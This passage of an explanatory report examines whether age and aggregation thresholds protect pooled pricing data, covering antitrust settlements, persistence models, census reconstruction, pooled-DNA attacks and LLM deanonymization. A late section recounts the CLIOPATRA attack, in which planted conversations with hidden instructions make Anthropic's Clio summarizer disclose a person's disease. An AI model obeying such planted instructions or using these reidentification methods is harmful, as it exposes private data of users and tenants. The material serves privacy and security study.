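Agri Stats agreed to follow the proposed judgment's terms while the court considers them, and the court approved this interim arrangement on May 18. The government published the proposed judgment on June 5 for 60 days of public comment. A judge can then enter it for ten years after finding that it is in the public interest. Agri Stats has also agreed to non-monetary settlements in private cases over turkey and chicken, and to settle one over pork, according to DTN's *DOJ Settles Agri Stats Antitrust Case* (2026).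 In August, chicken consumers asked for final approval of their settlement with the company, as Martin (2026) reported in *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms*.

The department's explanation of the settlement also gives its clearest answer on how old data must be to be safe, treating both age and aggregation as matters of degree. Averages and anonymous data can still be risky, and data several months old may describe the current market if its contracts come up for renewal only once or twice a year. That argument would have applied equally to a paper survey in 1996. People read the Agri Stats reports and acted on them, so the case did not test Mekki's claim about machine learning. Models came up in the RealPage case, where the department accepted training on sufficiently old data.

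### State laws without an age limit

New York is one of two states that have gone further than the federal agencies. Its law on rent-setting software, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2025, applies to software that collects data from two or more landlords, processes the data and recommends rents or lease terms. The definition covers historical as well as current prices, and it includes training an algorithm as a form of processing. Landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents based on such recommendations break the law.

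Using year-old data would therefore not help the vendor in New York, even if it deleted the leases after training its model. Averaging the data would not help either, because the definition depends on collecting the data and recommending a rent, regardless of the form the data take in between.

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers all industries, not just housing. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitor data to recommend or influence a price. It does not define "competitor data" and sets no age or aggregation threshold, so a model trained on five-year-old averages could meet the definition. But using such an algorithm is illegal only as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or if someone coerces another business into adopting the recommended price. Ash, Birch and Cedar could license the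 same model in California and argue that each had decided to do so independently.

Other legislatures are considering the subject. The Future of Privacy Forum's April report on data-driven pricing (2026) includes a three-page list of that year's US legislation.

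## How much old data reveals about the present

An age threshold protects a firm only if the firm's prices change enough during the wait. If Birch charges the same rents today as a year ago, a rival who reads its year-old leases knows its current rents. Mekki claims that old data can show what a particular rival is doing now and that it can teach lasting lessons. Both claims depend on how fast a market changes, which economists can measure.

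### A simple model of ageing

Take the gap between one landlord's rent and the market average. In the simplest model, part of this month's gap carries over from last month and the rest is random:

gap this month = ρ × gap last month + random change

ρ (rho) is the share of the gap that remains, on average, after one month. If ρ is 0.98, a landlord who charges $100 more than the average today will, on average, charge $94 more after three months and $78 more after a year. If ρ is 0.80, the $100 gap shrinks to $51 after three months and $7 after a year.

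The correlation between today's gap and the gap *k* months ago is ρ^*k*. Its square, ρ^(2*k*), is the share of today's variation among landlords that the old figures explain. The values of ρ in this table are illustrative.

| Monthly persistence | Data 3 months old explain | 12 months old | 36 months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 89% | 62% | 23% |
| 0.95 | 74% | 29% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 26% | under 1% | under 1% |

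After a three-month wait, figures can reveal most of what a rival wants to know in one market and about a quarter of it in another.

Explaining 62 percent of the variation still leaves a lot of room for error. If landlords' rents typically differ from the market average by $200, a rival who knows only the average will typically misjudge Birch's rent by that much. With a persistence of 0.98, a year-old figure reduces the typical error to $124, and a three-month-old figure reduces it to $68.

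The formula assumes that the rival has one old figure per landlord, but a vendor's training data may cover many years. Suppose half the variation in rents comes from lasting differences between buildings and half from monthly noise, such as one-off discounts. A single old rent then explains a quarter of today's variation. An average of many old rents explains half, however old they are, because the noise cancels. Mekki's point about algorithms that learn from large amounts of old data is strongest in markets like this.

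### Wages and rents

Pay differences between employers change slowly. In *Do Firm Effects Drift?*, Lachowska, Mas and colleagues (2020) used wage records from Washington State to estimate how much more or less each employer pays than other employers would pay the same worker. Among firms present in every year from 2002 to 2014, the 2002 and 2014 estimates had a correlation of 0.74, so the 2002 estimates explained about 55 percent of the variation in 2014, despite the Great Recession in between.

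Lachowska and colleagues' data best fit an annual persistence of 0.9765 in firms' pay premiums. At that rate, premiums from a year ago explain about 95 percent of the variation in current premiums, and a three-month wait barely reduces what the data reveal about the present. They also cite work on Sweden that found a rank correlation of about 0.66 between firms' premiums ten years apart.

These figures describe an employer's general level of pay. A planned raise or hiring budget, like those the oil companies allegedly exchanged in *Todd*, may go out of date within months. A three-month rule can therefore protect some items in a survey but not others.

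Montag and Verbrugge (2026) note in *Sticky Rents* that the typical American lease runs for 12 months, yet tenants who stay often pay the same rent for years. They attribute this to small landlords' fear that an increase will frustrate a good tenant into leaving. Rents change much less often in detached houses, which small landlords typically manage, than in large apartment buildings.

*Sticky Continuing-Tenant Rents*, a preliminary draft by Gallin, Loewenstein and colleagues (2024), uses a government survey that visits about 40,000 rental homes every six months. About 60 percent of continuing tenants now pay the same rent as six months earlier, while the rent is unchanged in just over 20 percent of homes with a new tenant. Both shares were about ten points higher before 2015, so a six-month-old rent is somewhat less likely to be exactly right than it used to be.

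But tenants move less often than they used to. The Cleveland Fed (2024) puts renter mobility at about 22 percent, down from about 31 percent in the early 2000s. This makes old leases more useful to a rival, because a larger share of them still describe the same tenant in the same apartment.

A rival may care less about what Birch's existing tenants pay than about what Birch would charge a new one. Gallin and colleagues estimate that in March 2024 tenants were paying on average 2.5 to 5 percent less than a new tenant might pay for the same home. Old leases therefore slightly understate current asking rents. The gap was much larger during the post-pandemic inflation, and it tends to grow the longer a tenant stays.

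### Bringing an old figure up to date

A rival can use public data to update an old figure. Suppose an apartment's rent was $1,800 a year ago and a public index shows that rents in the city have risen 3 percent since. A good guess at today's rent is $1,800 × 1.03, or $1,854. The citywide increase doesn't protect the landlord, because everyone can see it. Only the landlord's own departure from the market trend stays hidden, such as a decision to renovate the kitchen and charge $1,950.

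The rival can refine the guess if gaps from the market average tend to close over time. Suppose the average rent was $1,700 a year ago and is $1,751 now. The apartment was $100 above the average a year ago, or $103 after adjusting for the 3 percent rise. If 98 percent of the gap persists each month, about $81 of it should remain, so the best guess is $1,832. If 80 percent persists each month, the best guess is $1,758, hardly better than the public average.

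An age rule should therefore depend on how long the gap between a firm's price and the market's persists, rather than how long the price itself does. High inflation can make last year's prices look useless even though every firm keeps its place relative to the others. A regulator who measured how quickly prices change without subtracting the market's movement would set too short a waiting period.

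Some hospital contracts keep prices fixed relative to Medicare's until the contract changes. *Vertical Relationships* (Schrimpf, 2024), a set of lecture slides, summarizes Jacob Dorn's research on hospitals and insurers. Dorn used contracts from 2005 to 2015 in West Virginia, which unusually made them public. Small insurers agreed to long-term contracts that set prices at a fixed percentage of the rates paid by Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans. These contracts generally renewed automatically. The largest insurer signed multiyear contracts.

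Suppose a contract sets the price of an operation at 150 percent of the Medicare rate. If that rate is $10,000, the insurer pays $15,000. Three years later, Medicare pays $11,000. Anyone who knows the old price can work out that the insurer now pays exactly $16,500, because the private part of the price, the 150 percent, hasn't changed. A three-month age threshold would release the 150 percent when the contract might still have years to run.

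West Virginia is one small state, but hospitals elsewhere write similar contracts, which set prices either as a markup on a benchmark or as a discount from the hospital's list price. *Association Between Hospital-Insurer Contract Structure and Hospital Performance* (2021) classified claims from 1,889 hospitals by these two forms. Prices from a discount contract are harder for a rival to update, because the rival needs the hospital's new list price.

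A rival's estimate of a current price from an old one also depends on the index used. According to KFF's *Hospital Prices Have Risen Much Faster for Private Insurance Than Medicare*, the prices that private insurers pay hospitals rose 30 percent from April 2019 to April 2026, while Medicare's rates rose 21 percent. A rival who knew a private price of $10,000 from 2019 would estimate $13,000 with the first index and $12,100 with the second. The first is the better guess unless the contract ties the price to Medicare.

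The newest figures in public indexes can be the least reliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that the latest quarters of its index of new tenants' rents are prone to large revisions, because it learns of rent changes only gradually, as tenants move. For example, if a tenant moves in during December 2023 and is replaced a year later, the next survey of that home will change the index for late 2023. A rival updating a year-old rent may therefore have to use provisional index figures for most of that year.

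### What ages more slowly than a price

The 0.05 in the vendor's formula describes how tenants respond to a rent increase, not how much rent they pay. Rents could double without changing it, since the formula works with percentages. It goes out of date only if tenants start to respond differently, for example because new buildings nearby give them somewhere else to go.

A model trained on old leases can also be somewhat inaccurate and still recommend the more profitable rent increase. In the invented leases, Ash expected to gain $705 from an 8 percent increase and $540 from a 3 percent one. The model predicted that 75 percent of tenants would accept the larger increase, which remains the better choice as long as more than about 69 percent do. If every tenant still accepts 3 percent, acceptance could fall by 6 percentage points for each additional point of rent increase, a fifth more than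 the 5 the model learned, and 8 percent would still be the better choice.

Much of the recent evidence on how fast trained models lose accuracy comes from fields other than pricing. The closest parallel is a test in *StreamTab* (2026), which predicts who will connect with whom next in online networks by comparing each case with past examples whose outcomes are known. The test compared two versions that both used current network statistics, but one had its examples refreshed and the other had them left to age. A pricing model trained on old leases but given current market data at runtime is in much the same position.

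Fresh examples gave better predictions than old ones in ten of twelve comparisons, but usually not by much. On two of the four networks, one of student messages and one of online-course activity, the gain ranged from 0.03 to 2.31 points on a 100-point accuracy scale. The gap may differ for tenant data, since tenants may change their habits faster or more slowly than people on a message board.

Medical studies cover longer periods. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) trained models on one hospital system's records and tested them on another's. A method called ADAPT, designed to withstand change over time, lost 2.64 percent of its performance after two years. A more cautious method lost only 1.77 percent after eight years, although it was initially less accurate. Ordinary models may lose more because they are not designed to withstand change, but the results show that medical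 relations can remain useful for eight years.

Other work gives more support to age thresholds because it suggests that old models can become less useful. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) explains that when conditions change, the relation a model learned in training can differ from the one it needs later, which makes the model ineffective. Language models also perform worse on text written after their training data end, according to research cited in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026).

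*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) lists economic cycles, new regulation, demographic change and the effects of models' own decisions among the causes of such shift. The last cause could matter for rents. If most landlords in a city begin to ask for 8 percent increases, tenants have fewer cheaper apartments to move to, and more of them may stay. The old slope would then be wrong, and the change would encourage landlords to raise rents further.

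### Identities and traits in old text

The records used to train a model may include text, such as maintenance requests or a leasing agent's notes. Removing names from old text protects people less than it once did, because language models can combine clues that seem harmless separately. If a tenant asks for repairs after a night shift and mentions her brother's restaurant, a model may have enough to identify her.

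In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from clues scattered across online posts. The models' main advantage over a human investigator was their lower cost. In later studies, models identified people by name.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarized each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to a model that could search the web. The model correctly named 226 people, or 67 percent, and 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The same approach identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, as far as the researchers could verify by hand.

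Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the forum users were easier to identify than most people, since anyone who links to a LinkedIn page is not trying hard to hide. In another test, which bears directly on the age of data, they split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part and had software match the two. Language models did this substantially better than older methods, so a person's older writing could still be linked to their newer writing.

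For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had given public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, which let them check every answer. The five best of 15 model configurations named the right person in 47 to 48 percent of interviews, and two of the five used models whose weights anyone can download. Some models identified 15 to 28 percent of the people without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

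Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organizations in a sample of interviews whose subjects models had identified. At least one model still found the right person in 85 percent of them. Telling models to respect privacy reduced their accuracy from 75 to 22 percent, but in 37 percent of the cases where a name was withheld, the model had already found it. The subjects all had a public presence online, which many tenants and nurses lack.

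Neither study tested business records, but staff at Agri Stats' subscribers made the same kind of inference when they used their knowledge of the industry to identify anonymous plants from unusual products. A language model could plausibly do some of this for a competitor without such staff.

Waiting can even increase the risk for anonymous records. Wen and Li cite a 2009 argument by the legal scholar Paul Ohm that data which look anonymous when released may become identifiable as other information accumulates. A lease from 2020 is less informative about rents in 2026 than about rents in 2020, but by 2026 a rival or a stalker has more public information and better software to work out whose lease it was.

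### When an age limit works

Old data lose value, sometimes abruptly. A lease figure is right until the lease ends and may then be far off. In the Washington wage data, the variation in firms' pay premiums grew by about 40 percent during the Great Recession. Premiums also changed more at new firms than at established ones. For new firms, premiums in 2003 and 2014 had a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.79 for all firms, so the 2003 premiums explained 21 percent of the variation in 2014 instead of 62 percent.

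Age thresholds work well in markets where each firm's prices depend on its own fast-changing conditions, such as unsold stock or spare capacity. For example, a hotel's rate for last Tuesday reveals little about how many rooms it needs to fill tonight. The thresholds work better in markets with many new firms than in those with a few established ones. They work poorly for pay levels and for long contracts tied to a public benchmark.

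A regulator could set the limit from measurements instead of choosing a round number. It would collect several years of past prices, subtract the market's movement and estimate the monthly persistence of each firm's gap. Then it would decide what share of today's variation, *s*, old data may explain. The required wait in months is

*k* = ln *s* ÷ (2 × ln ρ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the regulator allows 10 percent, the wait is a little over five months at a persistence of 0.80 and almost five years at 0.98. For the wage premiums in Washington it would be about 48 years, which is another way of saying that no practical age limit works for them.

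By the same formula, the existing three-month wait keeps the share below 10 percent only if ρ is below about 0.68, meaning that a firm's gap from the market shrinks by about a third or more every month. The RealPage settlement's twelve-month minimum age for training data does so only if ρ is below about 0.91.

It is safer to measure persistence in a calm period, because an estimate from a crisis would make the wait too short for normal times. The estimate should use every old figure a rival could have, not just the most recent, because a rival could average out the noise. Where contracts fix prices, the wait should start when the contract ends, since an eleven-month-old rent may still be the current one.

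This calculation covers disclosure of a rival's current price. To find out whether an age limit also prevents use of that information, a regulator would have to train the model once on fresh data and once on data older than the limit, then compare the rents each version recommends. If they are nearly the same, the limit has not removed what landlords gain from pooling their data. The vendor has the data for this test but benefits from a short limit, so someone else should run it.

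## How individual figures are recovered from aggregates

An age threshold protects a firm only in a market that changes over time. Averaging, the safety zone's other main protection, should work on data of any age, because a reader who sees the average of five firms can't tell from that alone what any one of them pays. How well it works depends on what else the reader knows.

### Subtraction and differencing

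Suppose five hospitals take part in a survey, and the average wage for a nurse is $42.00 an hour. Each hospital counts equally, so the five wages add up to $210. A hospital that pays $40 can subtract its own wage and divide the remaining $170 by four to learn that its rivals pay $42.50 on average, which an outsider can't calculate from the survey average. If two hospitals share their wages with each other, they can calculate the average of the other three, and four hospitals together can calculate the fifth's exact wage.

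Repeated surveys reveal more because they can be compared. When a sixth hospital joins the following year, the average rises from $42.00 to $42.50. The wages add up to $255, up from $210, so if the other five hospitals have not changed their pay, the new one pays $45.00. Anyone with both surveys can calculate this, even if they contributed no data. This method, called differencing, works even though both surveys cover at least five hospitals and no hospital has more than a fifth of the weight in either average.

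The estimate is less accurate if other wages change too. If the first five hospitals had each given a 1 percent raise, their wages would add up to $212.10, and the newcomer would actually be paying $42.90. If the other wages stay the same, averages published to the nearest cent give the newcomer's wage to within about 6 cents, but rounding them to the nearest dollar increases the possible error to as much as $5.50.

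An average reveals each contributor's figure when a reader knows that the figures are the same. For example, if a reader knows that all five hospitals in a wage average follow the same union scale, they can infer that each hospital pays the average wage.

### Rules about the largest contributor

The safety zone's 25 percent cap on each contributor's share keeps any one of them from dominating an average, and it also limits what subtraction can reveal. Without a cap, a hospital with 5 percent of the nurses in a survey could subtract its own data and get an average in which a rival with 80 percent counts for 84 percent. Under the cap, no rival can account for more than a third of what remains after one hospital subtracts its data.

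Statistical agencies use similar rules when they publish totals such as sales or payrolls. Under a dominance rule, an agency withholds a total if its largest one, two or three contributors account for more than a set share of it. The p-percent rule considers a likely attacker, the second-largest contributor, which could estimate the largest contributor's figure by subtracting its own from the total. The agency withholds the total if that estimate would be within *p* percent of the true figure.

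Say three hospitals have payrolls of $60 million, $35 million and $5 million. The second-largest hospital can subtract its own payroll from the $100 million total and estimate the largest payroll at $65 million, about 8 percent too high. With *p* set at 10, the agency would withhold the total because the estimate is within 10 percent of the true figure. If the smallest payroll were $10 million, the estimate would be $70 million, about 17 percent too high, and the agency would publish the total.

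By this standard the safety zone was strict. If no contributor exceeds 25 percent of the total, the second-largest contributor's estimate of the largest contributor's figure is at least three times the true value. The 70 percent cap in the Agri Stats settlement is much looser, because it permits shares of 70, 25 and 5 percent, for which the estimate is only 7 percent too high.

But an agency that applies these rules to one table at a time will miss differencing. The sixth hospital's wage was recovered by comparing two surveys that each complied with the rules.

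### Tables as equations

Every published average is an equation whose unknowns are the contributors' figures. With enough equations, a reader can solve for every figure.

Suppose each of the six hospitals lacks one service that the other five offer, such as an emergency room or a maternity ward. For each of these services, the survey firm publishes the average wage at the five hospitals that offer it.

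| Hospital left out | Average of the other five |
|---|---|
| A | $43.00 |
| B | $42.80 |
| C | $42.60 |
| D | $42.40 |
| E | $42.20 |
| F | $42.00 |

Each hospital appears in five of these averages and makes up a fifth of each, so the six averages add up to the sum of all six wages, $255. The wages of the five hospitals in the first row add up to 5 × $43.00, or $215, so hospital A must pay $40. The same calculation gives $41, $42, $43, $44 and $45 for the others. Besides the averages, an outsider needs to know only which hospital lacks which service. Every average covers five hospitals with equal weight. The safety zone's ban on identifying contributors would rule the survey out, but only if whoever checks it looks at all six averages together.

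Real tables are messier, so attackers use software. ACM Queue (2018) describes turning published tables into mathematical constraints and finding a set of records that satisfies them all. Counts of people are easier to solve for than wages because the answers must be non-negative whole numbers.

Adding errors to published counts can protect individuals, but small errors can fail against an attacker who asks many questions. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim considered *n* people, each with a secret yes or no, and an attacker who may ask how many people in any group have a yes. They showed that if the errors in the answers are small compared with the square root of *n*, the attacker can recover nearly everyone's secret by asking about on the order of *n* × (log *n*)² random groups, with a feasible amount of computing. For 10,000 people the square root is 100, so an error of three or four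 people in each answer would not protect them.

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, an explanation by privacy researchers, quotes a standard textbook on the general lesson: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy." Differential privacy grew out of this result and adds deliberate noise as a remedy. Noise distorts figures for small groups more. An error equal to the square root of the group's size is 1 percent for a group of 10,000 people, but about 45 percent for a group of five.

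The attacker also has to know who is in each group. According to *Anonymization*, a review of the field, later researchers extended the attack to ordinary cross-tabulations and to the results of linear and logistic regression, but assumed an attacker who already knows everything about everyone except one sensitive fact. That assumption is more realistic for six hospitals whose managers have worked in the same city for years than for a population of strangers.

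The extension to regression matters for trained models because the vendor's renewal formula is a regression. Its two parameters give an attacker only two equations for eight leases. If the vendor fitted a separate formula for each neighborhood and month, using overlapping sets of leases, an attacker would have many more equations.

### The 2010 census

*Anonymization* found only one documented case of a successful attack of this kind on real published tables. The US Census Bureau carried it out to test whether an outsider could rebuild individual answers to its 2010 census from the tables it had released.

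The Bureau had treated tables as much safer than records. It released individual records only for a 10 percent sample of people, and only for areas with at least 100,000 residents. Yet it published tables for each census block, which can have a single resident. Before making the tables, it swapped some households between places for further protection. It released more than 150 billion statistics in all.

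Residents' records in small blocks can be recovered without software. One table shows that a block in Yankton, South Dakota, had one resident, who was white. Another shows that this resident was a man between 25 and 29, and a third shows that he was not Hispanic. A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, and only one set of 16 records fits all of its tables.

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, did the same for the whole country. They used 34 of the Bureau's 180 sets of tables to solve for each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. When ages are sorted into 38 groups, only one set of records fits the tables in 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker can confirm this from public data alone. When the researchers left out two of the 34, the number of people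 in such blocks fell by about 14 million.

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected to an early version of this work, in which the Bureau reported that 46.48 percent of its rebuilt records matched a real person in the same block on exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2021), they simulated what random guessing would achieve. A randomly chosen age and sex matched somebody in the block 52.6 percent of the time, and assigning everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity was right 77.8 percent of the time. Together, these two guesses give a match rate of 40.9 percent, not far below the Bureau's. They also found that large blocks had three times the match rate of small ones, although reconstruction ought to work best on small blocks. Chance explains that pattern well, because a large block is more likely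 to contain someone of any given age and sex.

The reconstruction was least accurate on exact age, because the block tables mostly give ages in groups and the software had to guess the year. Ruggles and Van Riper wrote that anyone can easily rearrange the main table into individual records that are nearly perfect apart from exact age. Abowd and colleagues later found that 91.9 percent of their reconstructed records matched the confidential census by age group, but only 46.6 percent matched by exact age. Both groups therefore agreed that outsiders could rebuild most of the records, but disagreed about whether this exposed anybody.

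To test that, the Bureau linked the rebuilt records to commercial lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. Overall, the results support the critics, because the attack identified the right person with the right race and ethnicity in 41 percent of links, while guessing the most common race and ethnicity in the block was correct in 46 percent.

The Census Bureau replies that a match rate is the wrong measure. In 2020, 96.7 percent of the residents of Lincoln County, West Virginia, were white, so anyone could guess that a particular resident is white, whether or not she answered the census. The Bureau holds that only what an attacker learns because she answered should count against it. In *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023) argue for comparing what an attacker could learn with and without her answer. The same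 comparison separates memorization from generalization in a trained model.

The Bureau therefore looked at people who differ from most of their neighbors. About 3.4 million people lived in a block with only one possible solution, were the only person there of their sex and age group, and were not of the block's most common race or ethnicity. Given accurate names, addresses, sexes and ages, the attack linked 2.4 million of them to a rebuilt record, and 95 percent of those links gave the right race and ethnicity. Guessing the most common answer was right for 2.5 percent, and guessing in proportion to the block's makeup was right for 20 percent.

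Another critic, Muralidhar (2022), argued in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each giving people different identities. This objection fails for the blocks covered by the 97 million figure, since only one reconstruction fits them. Across the whole country, Abowd and colleagues calculated that no more than 20.1 percent of records could differ from the confidential ones on any feature, again using age groups.

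The Bureau's case is strong for these 3.4 million people, about 1 percent of the population, but weaker on actual harm. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, points out that there is no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal the answers of an identified person. Ruggles and Van Riper add that an intruder could often find someone's age, sex or race more easily in voter registration records. Abowd and colleagues respond that similar attacks on the household tables, which they did not attempt, could expose more sensitive facts, such as a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more occupants than a lease allows.

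The census experiment is only partial evidence about minimum group sizes, because the Bureau published counts of one person, which a five-person minimum would have prevented. It shows more clearly what happens when a publisher judges each table separately and releases billions of overlapping figures.

### Finding one person in pooled DNA

With enough statistics about a group, an attacker can find a person in it even if the group is very large. Geneticists look for the causes of a disease by comparing patients with other people at hundreds of thousands of places in the genome where DNA commonly varies, and they can publish how frequent each variant is in each group. Researchers had assumed that nobody could identify a person from these frequencies until *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed how to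 do it.

Suppose a variant has a frequency of 50 percent in the general population and 50.1 percent among 500 patients. A man with two copies of the variant has a frequency of 100 percent, which is slightly closer to the patients' figure. One such difference is almost no evidence that he is a patient. But if he is one, his DNA has shifted the group's figures slightly toward his own at many places in the genome.

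At each place, Homer and colleagues take the man's distance from the general population and subtract his distance from the group. If he isn't in the group, these differences should average about zero. They then calculate

*T* = average difference ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √*s*)

where *s* is the number of places. With 500,000 places, √*s* is about 707. An average difference of only one two-hundredth of a standard deviation then gives a *T* of about 3.5. If the places were independent of one another, chance would produce a value that high about once in 5,000 tries.

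Homer and colleagues tested the method on laboratory mixtures, some with DNA from more than 200 people, and detected individuals who had supplied less than 0.1 percent of the DNA. The attacker needs the person's own genetic data and a reference population with similar ancestry. The attacker learns only that the person was in the group, but if the group consists of patients, that reveals a diagnosis.

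The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of this research, responded in 2008 by removing pooled genetic statistics from its public websites and giving them only to approved researchers. In 2018 it made most of them public again, but kept restrictions on studies that institutions consider sensitive.

A minimum group size of 500 would not have protected the man in the example. A five-firm rule also does not limit how many figures a survey may publish about the same five firms. This attack threatens firms less, because taking part in a wage survey is rarely a secret.

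### Minimum group sizes in AI systems

AI companies use minimum group sizes when they study what people ask their assistants. OpenAI publishes results from one such system only if they cover at least 100 users. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, built a system called Clio, described in Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024). A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries into clusters and drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Another model writes a short description of each remaining cluster, and a final check removes descriptions that contain private information.

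In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final descriptions. They offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because such guarantees are hard to apply to free text. Instead, they rely on the layers of privacy protection to correct one another's mistakes.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio much as the four hospitals worked out the fifth's wage. Suppose Clio only describes clusters of at least 50 conversations, and the attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker plants 49 conversations about a patient who matches. Clio then describes the cluster only if the real person's conversation joins it. The planted conversations also contain hidden instructions that get the model to name the real person's disease in its description.

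The researchers hid 100 invented medical conversations, one at a time, among 1,000 real ones from a public collection. When Claude models ran the copy of Clio, the attacker identified the disease in 34 to 39 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for a model that guessed without seeing Clio's output. When Alibaba's Qwen models ran it, the rate was 71 to 81 percent. In a more cautious attack on the Claude models, the attacker answered only when a matching description appeared, which happened in 17 percent of cases, and every answer was right.

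In a test across four families of models, the model that ran the final privacy check flagged none of the 163 descriptions that revealed the disease. Its explanation was often that an age, a gender and an illness were too generic to identify anybody.

The attack is weaker in larger samples, where planted conversations are less likely to end up in the same cluster as the target. An attacker who knew five symptoms extracted the disease from 26 percent of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8 percent among 10,000 and 2 percent among 100,000. Clio normally handles far more than 1,000 conversations, so the lower figures are more realistic. But the answers were still right every time, so the attack remains serious for the few targets it succeeds against.

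Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when the researchers reported it, and said it was exploring better filters and limits on access. But *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot that widened access in the spring of 2026. Three outside research groups received Clio results drawn from about 250,000 conversations each, and Anthropic published those results in August.

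Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains why the company does not consider planted conversations a serious risk. An attacker would not know the sampling period or the research question in advance. The conversations would have to be picked in random sampling, form a tight enough cluster and pass both automated and human review. Anthropic accepts that the attack could work, but thinks it would take far more effort than the results are worth. It also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed.

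Random sampling makes it much harder to recover an individual figure by planting conversations. If a study samples one conversation in 100, an attacker must plant about 4,900 to get 49 into the sample, and can't control exactly how many are selected. The target's own conversation has a 1 percent chance of being included.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider outside researchers, or people they know, who learn a study's details before it runs. They also cite reports that malicious users already flood Claude with automated conversations. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, but for a different reason: the specialists linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. A higher minimum makes planting harder, but an attacker can still plant 999 when the minimum is 1,000. In *Research highlight*, the privacy researcher who blogs as Ted writes that specialists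 have known about this weakness of minimum group sizes for decades, and notes that the experiments did not target the live system or real users' data.

Anthropic also describes a simpler leak that doesn't require planting anything. Suppose the results for a cluster of 100 conversations show that 70 percent had low frustration and 29 percent medium. Clio suppresses the remaining category because it is too small, but a reader can tell that one conversation had high frustration. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it exposes an identifiable person or group.

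These minimums all assume the contributors are genuine and separate. A hospital chain could work out the fifth firm's figure in a five-firm wage survey by enrolling four hospitals it secretly controls.

### When the aggregate is the secret

Sometimes a group figure is confidential even if no user can be identified from it. Tamkin and colleagues note that AI companies hesitate to release usage data partly because competitors could learn about their customers from it.

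A rival can try to extract such a figure from a trained model by property inference (some researchers call it distribution inference). *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) describes the original version of the problem, in which an attacker must tell which of two candidate descriptions matches the model's training data. For example, a rival might want to know whether Birch usually offers its tenants increases of 3 percent or 8 percent.

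*QuanText* (2026) describes two ways to attack language models. In the simpler one, attackers have the model generate many samples, label them and count how often the property they want to measure appears. If a model trained on Birch's letters to tenants generates new letters that mostly offer 8 percent, Birch's own letters probably did too.

The other method requires access to the model's parameters and some similar data. The rival could write two sets of artificial letters, one with mostly 3 percent increases and one with mostly 8 percent, and train several models, called shadow models, on each set. The rival then looks for differences between the two groups and checks which one the vendor's model resembles.

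Extracting individual training records is a poor substitute for either method. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* explains that the records an attacker extracts are usually an unrepresentative sample, so their average can be misleading.

An aggregation threshold that counts records does not protect a firm that supplies all the records behind an average. If the landlord Birch supplies 1,000 leases, each lease contributes little to the average, so every tenant is well hidden, but the average still describes only Birch. A threshold that protects firms has to count firms, and even five landlords may not be enough if the model's inputs include a distinguishing detail, such as the neighborhood where Birch owns most of the buildings.

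Most existing defenses are designed for classifiers, models that sort cases into categories. *QuanText* proposes changing the text before release, so that the protection does not depend on which model someone later trains.

### What a threshold achieves

Thresholds work well for a single table with many contributors, if the publisher releases it only once and its readers have no outside knowledge. An outsider who learns that five hospitals pay $42.00 on average has one equation with five unknowns, so they cannot calculate what any one hospital pays.

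Suppose wages in the region typically differ from the regional average by $2.00, and the outsider already knows that average. If the hospitals set their wages independently, the five-hospital survey reduces the typical error in a guess about one hospital from $2.00 to about $1.79. With 50 hospitals, the error would be $1.98, so the survey would reveal almost nothing about any one of them. A participant in the five-hospital survey can subtract its own wage from the total, which lowers its error slightly further, to $1.73.

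A survey manager can come close to meeting these conditions by keeping the same contributors from one survey to the next, rounding the results, publishing few breakdowns and checking who owns each contributor. The vendor's pricing model is much further from meeting them, because Ash can enter any number of apartments, and each recommended rent gives it another equation about the leases used to build the model.

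## How models memorize records, and whether old ones fade

Ash would not need equations if the vendor's model had memorized some of the leases in full. Researchers have developed several tests for this kind of memorization, mostly on language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The tests are also relevant to age thresholds, which are based on the assumption that a record becomes harmless as it gets older.

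### What counts as memorized

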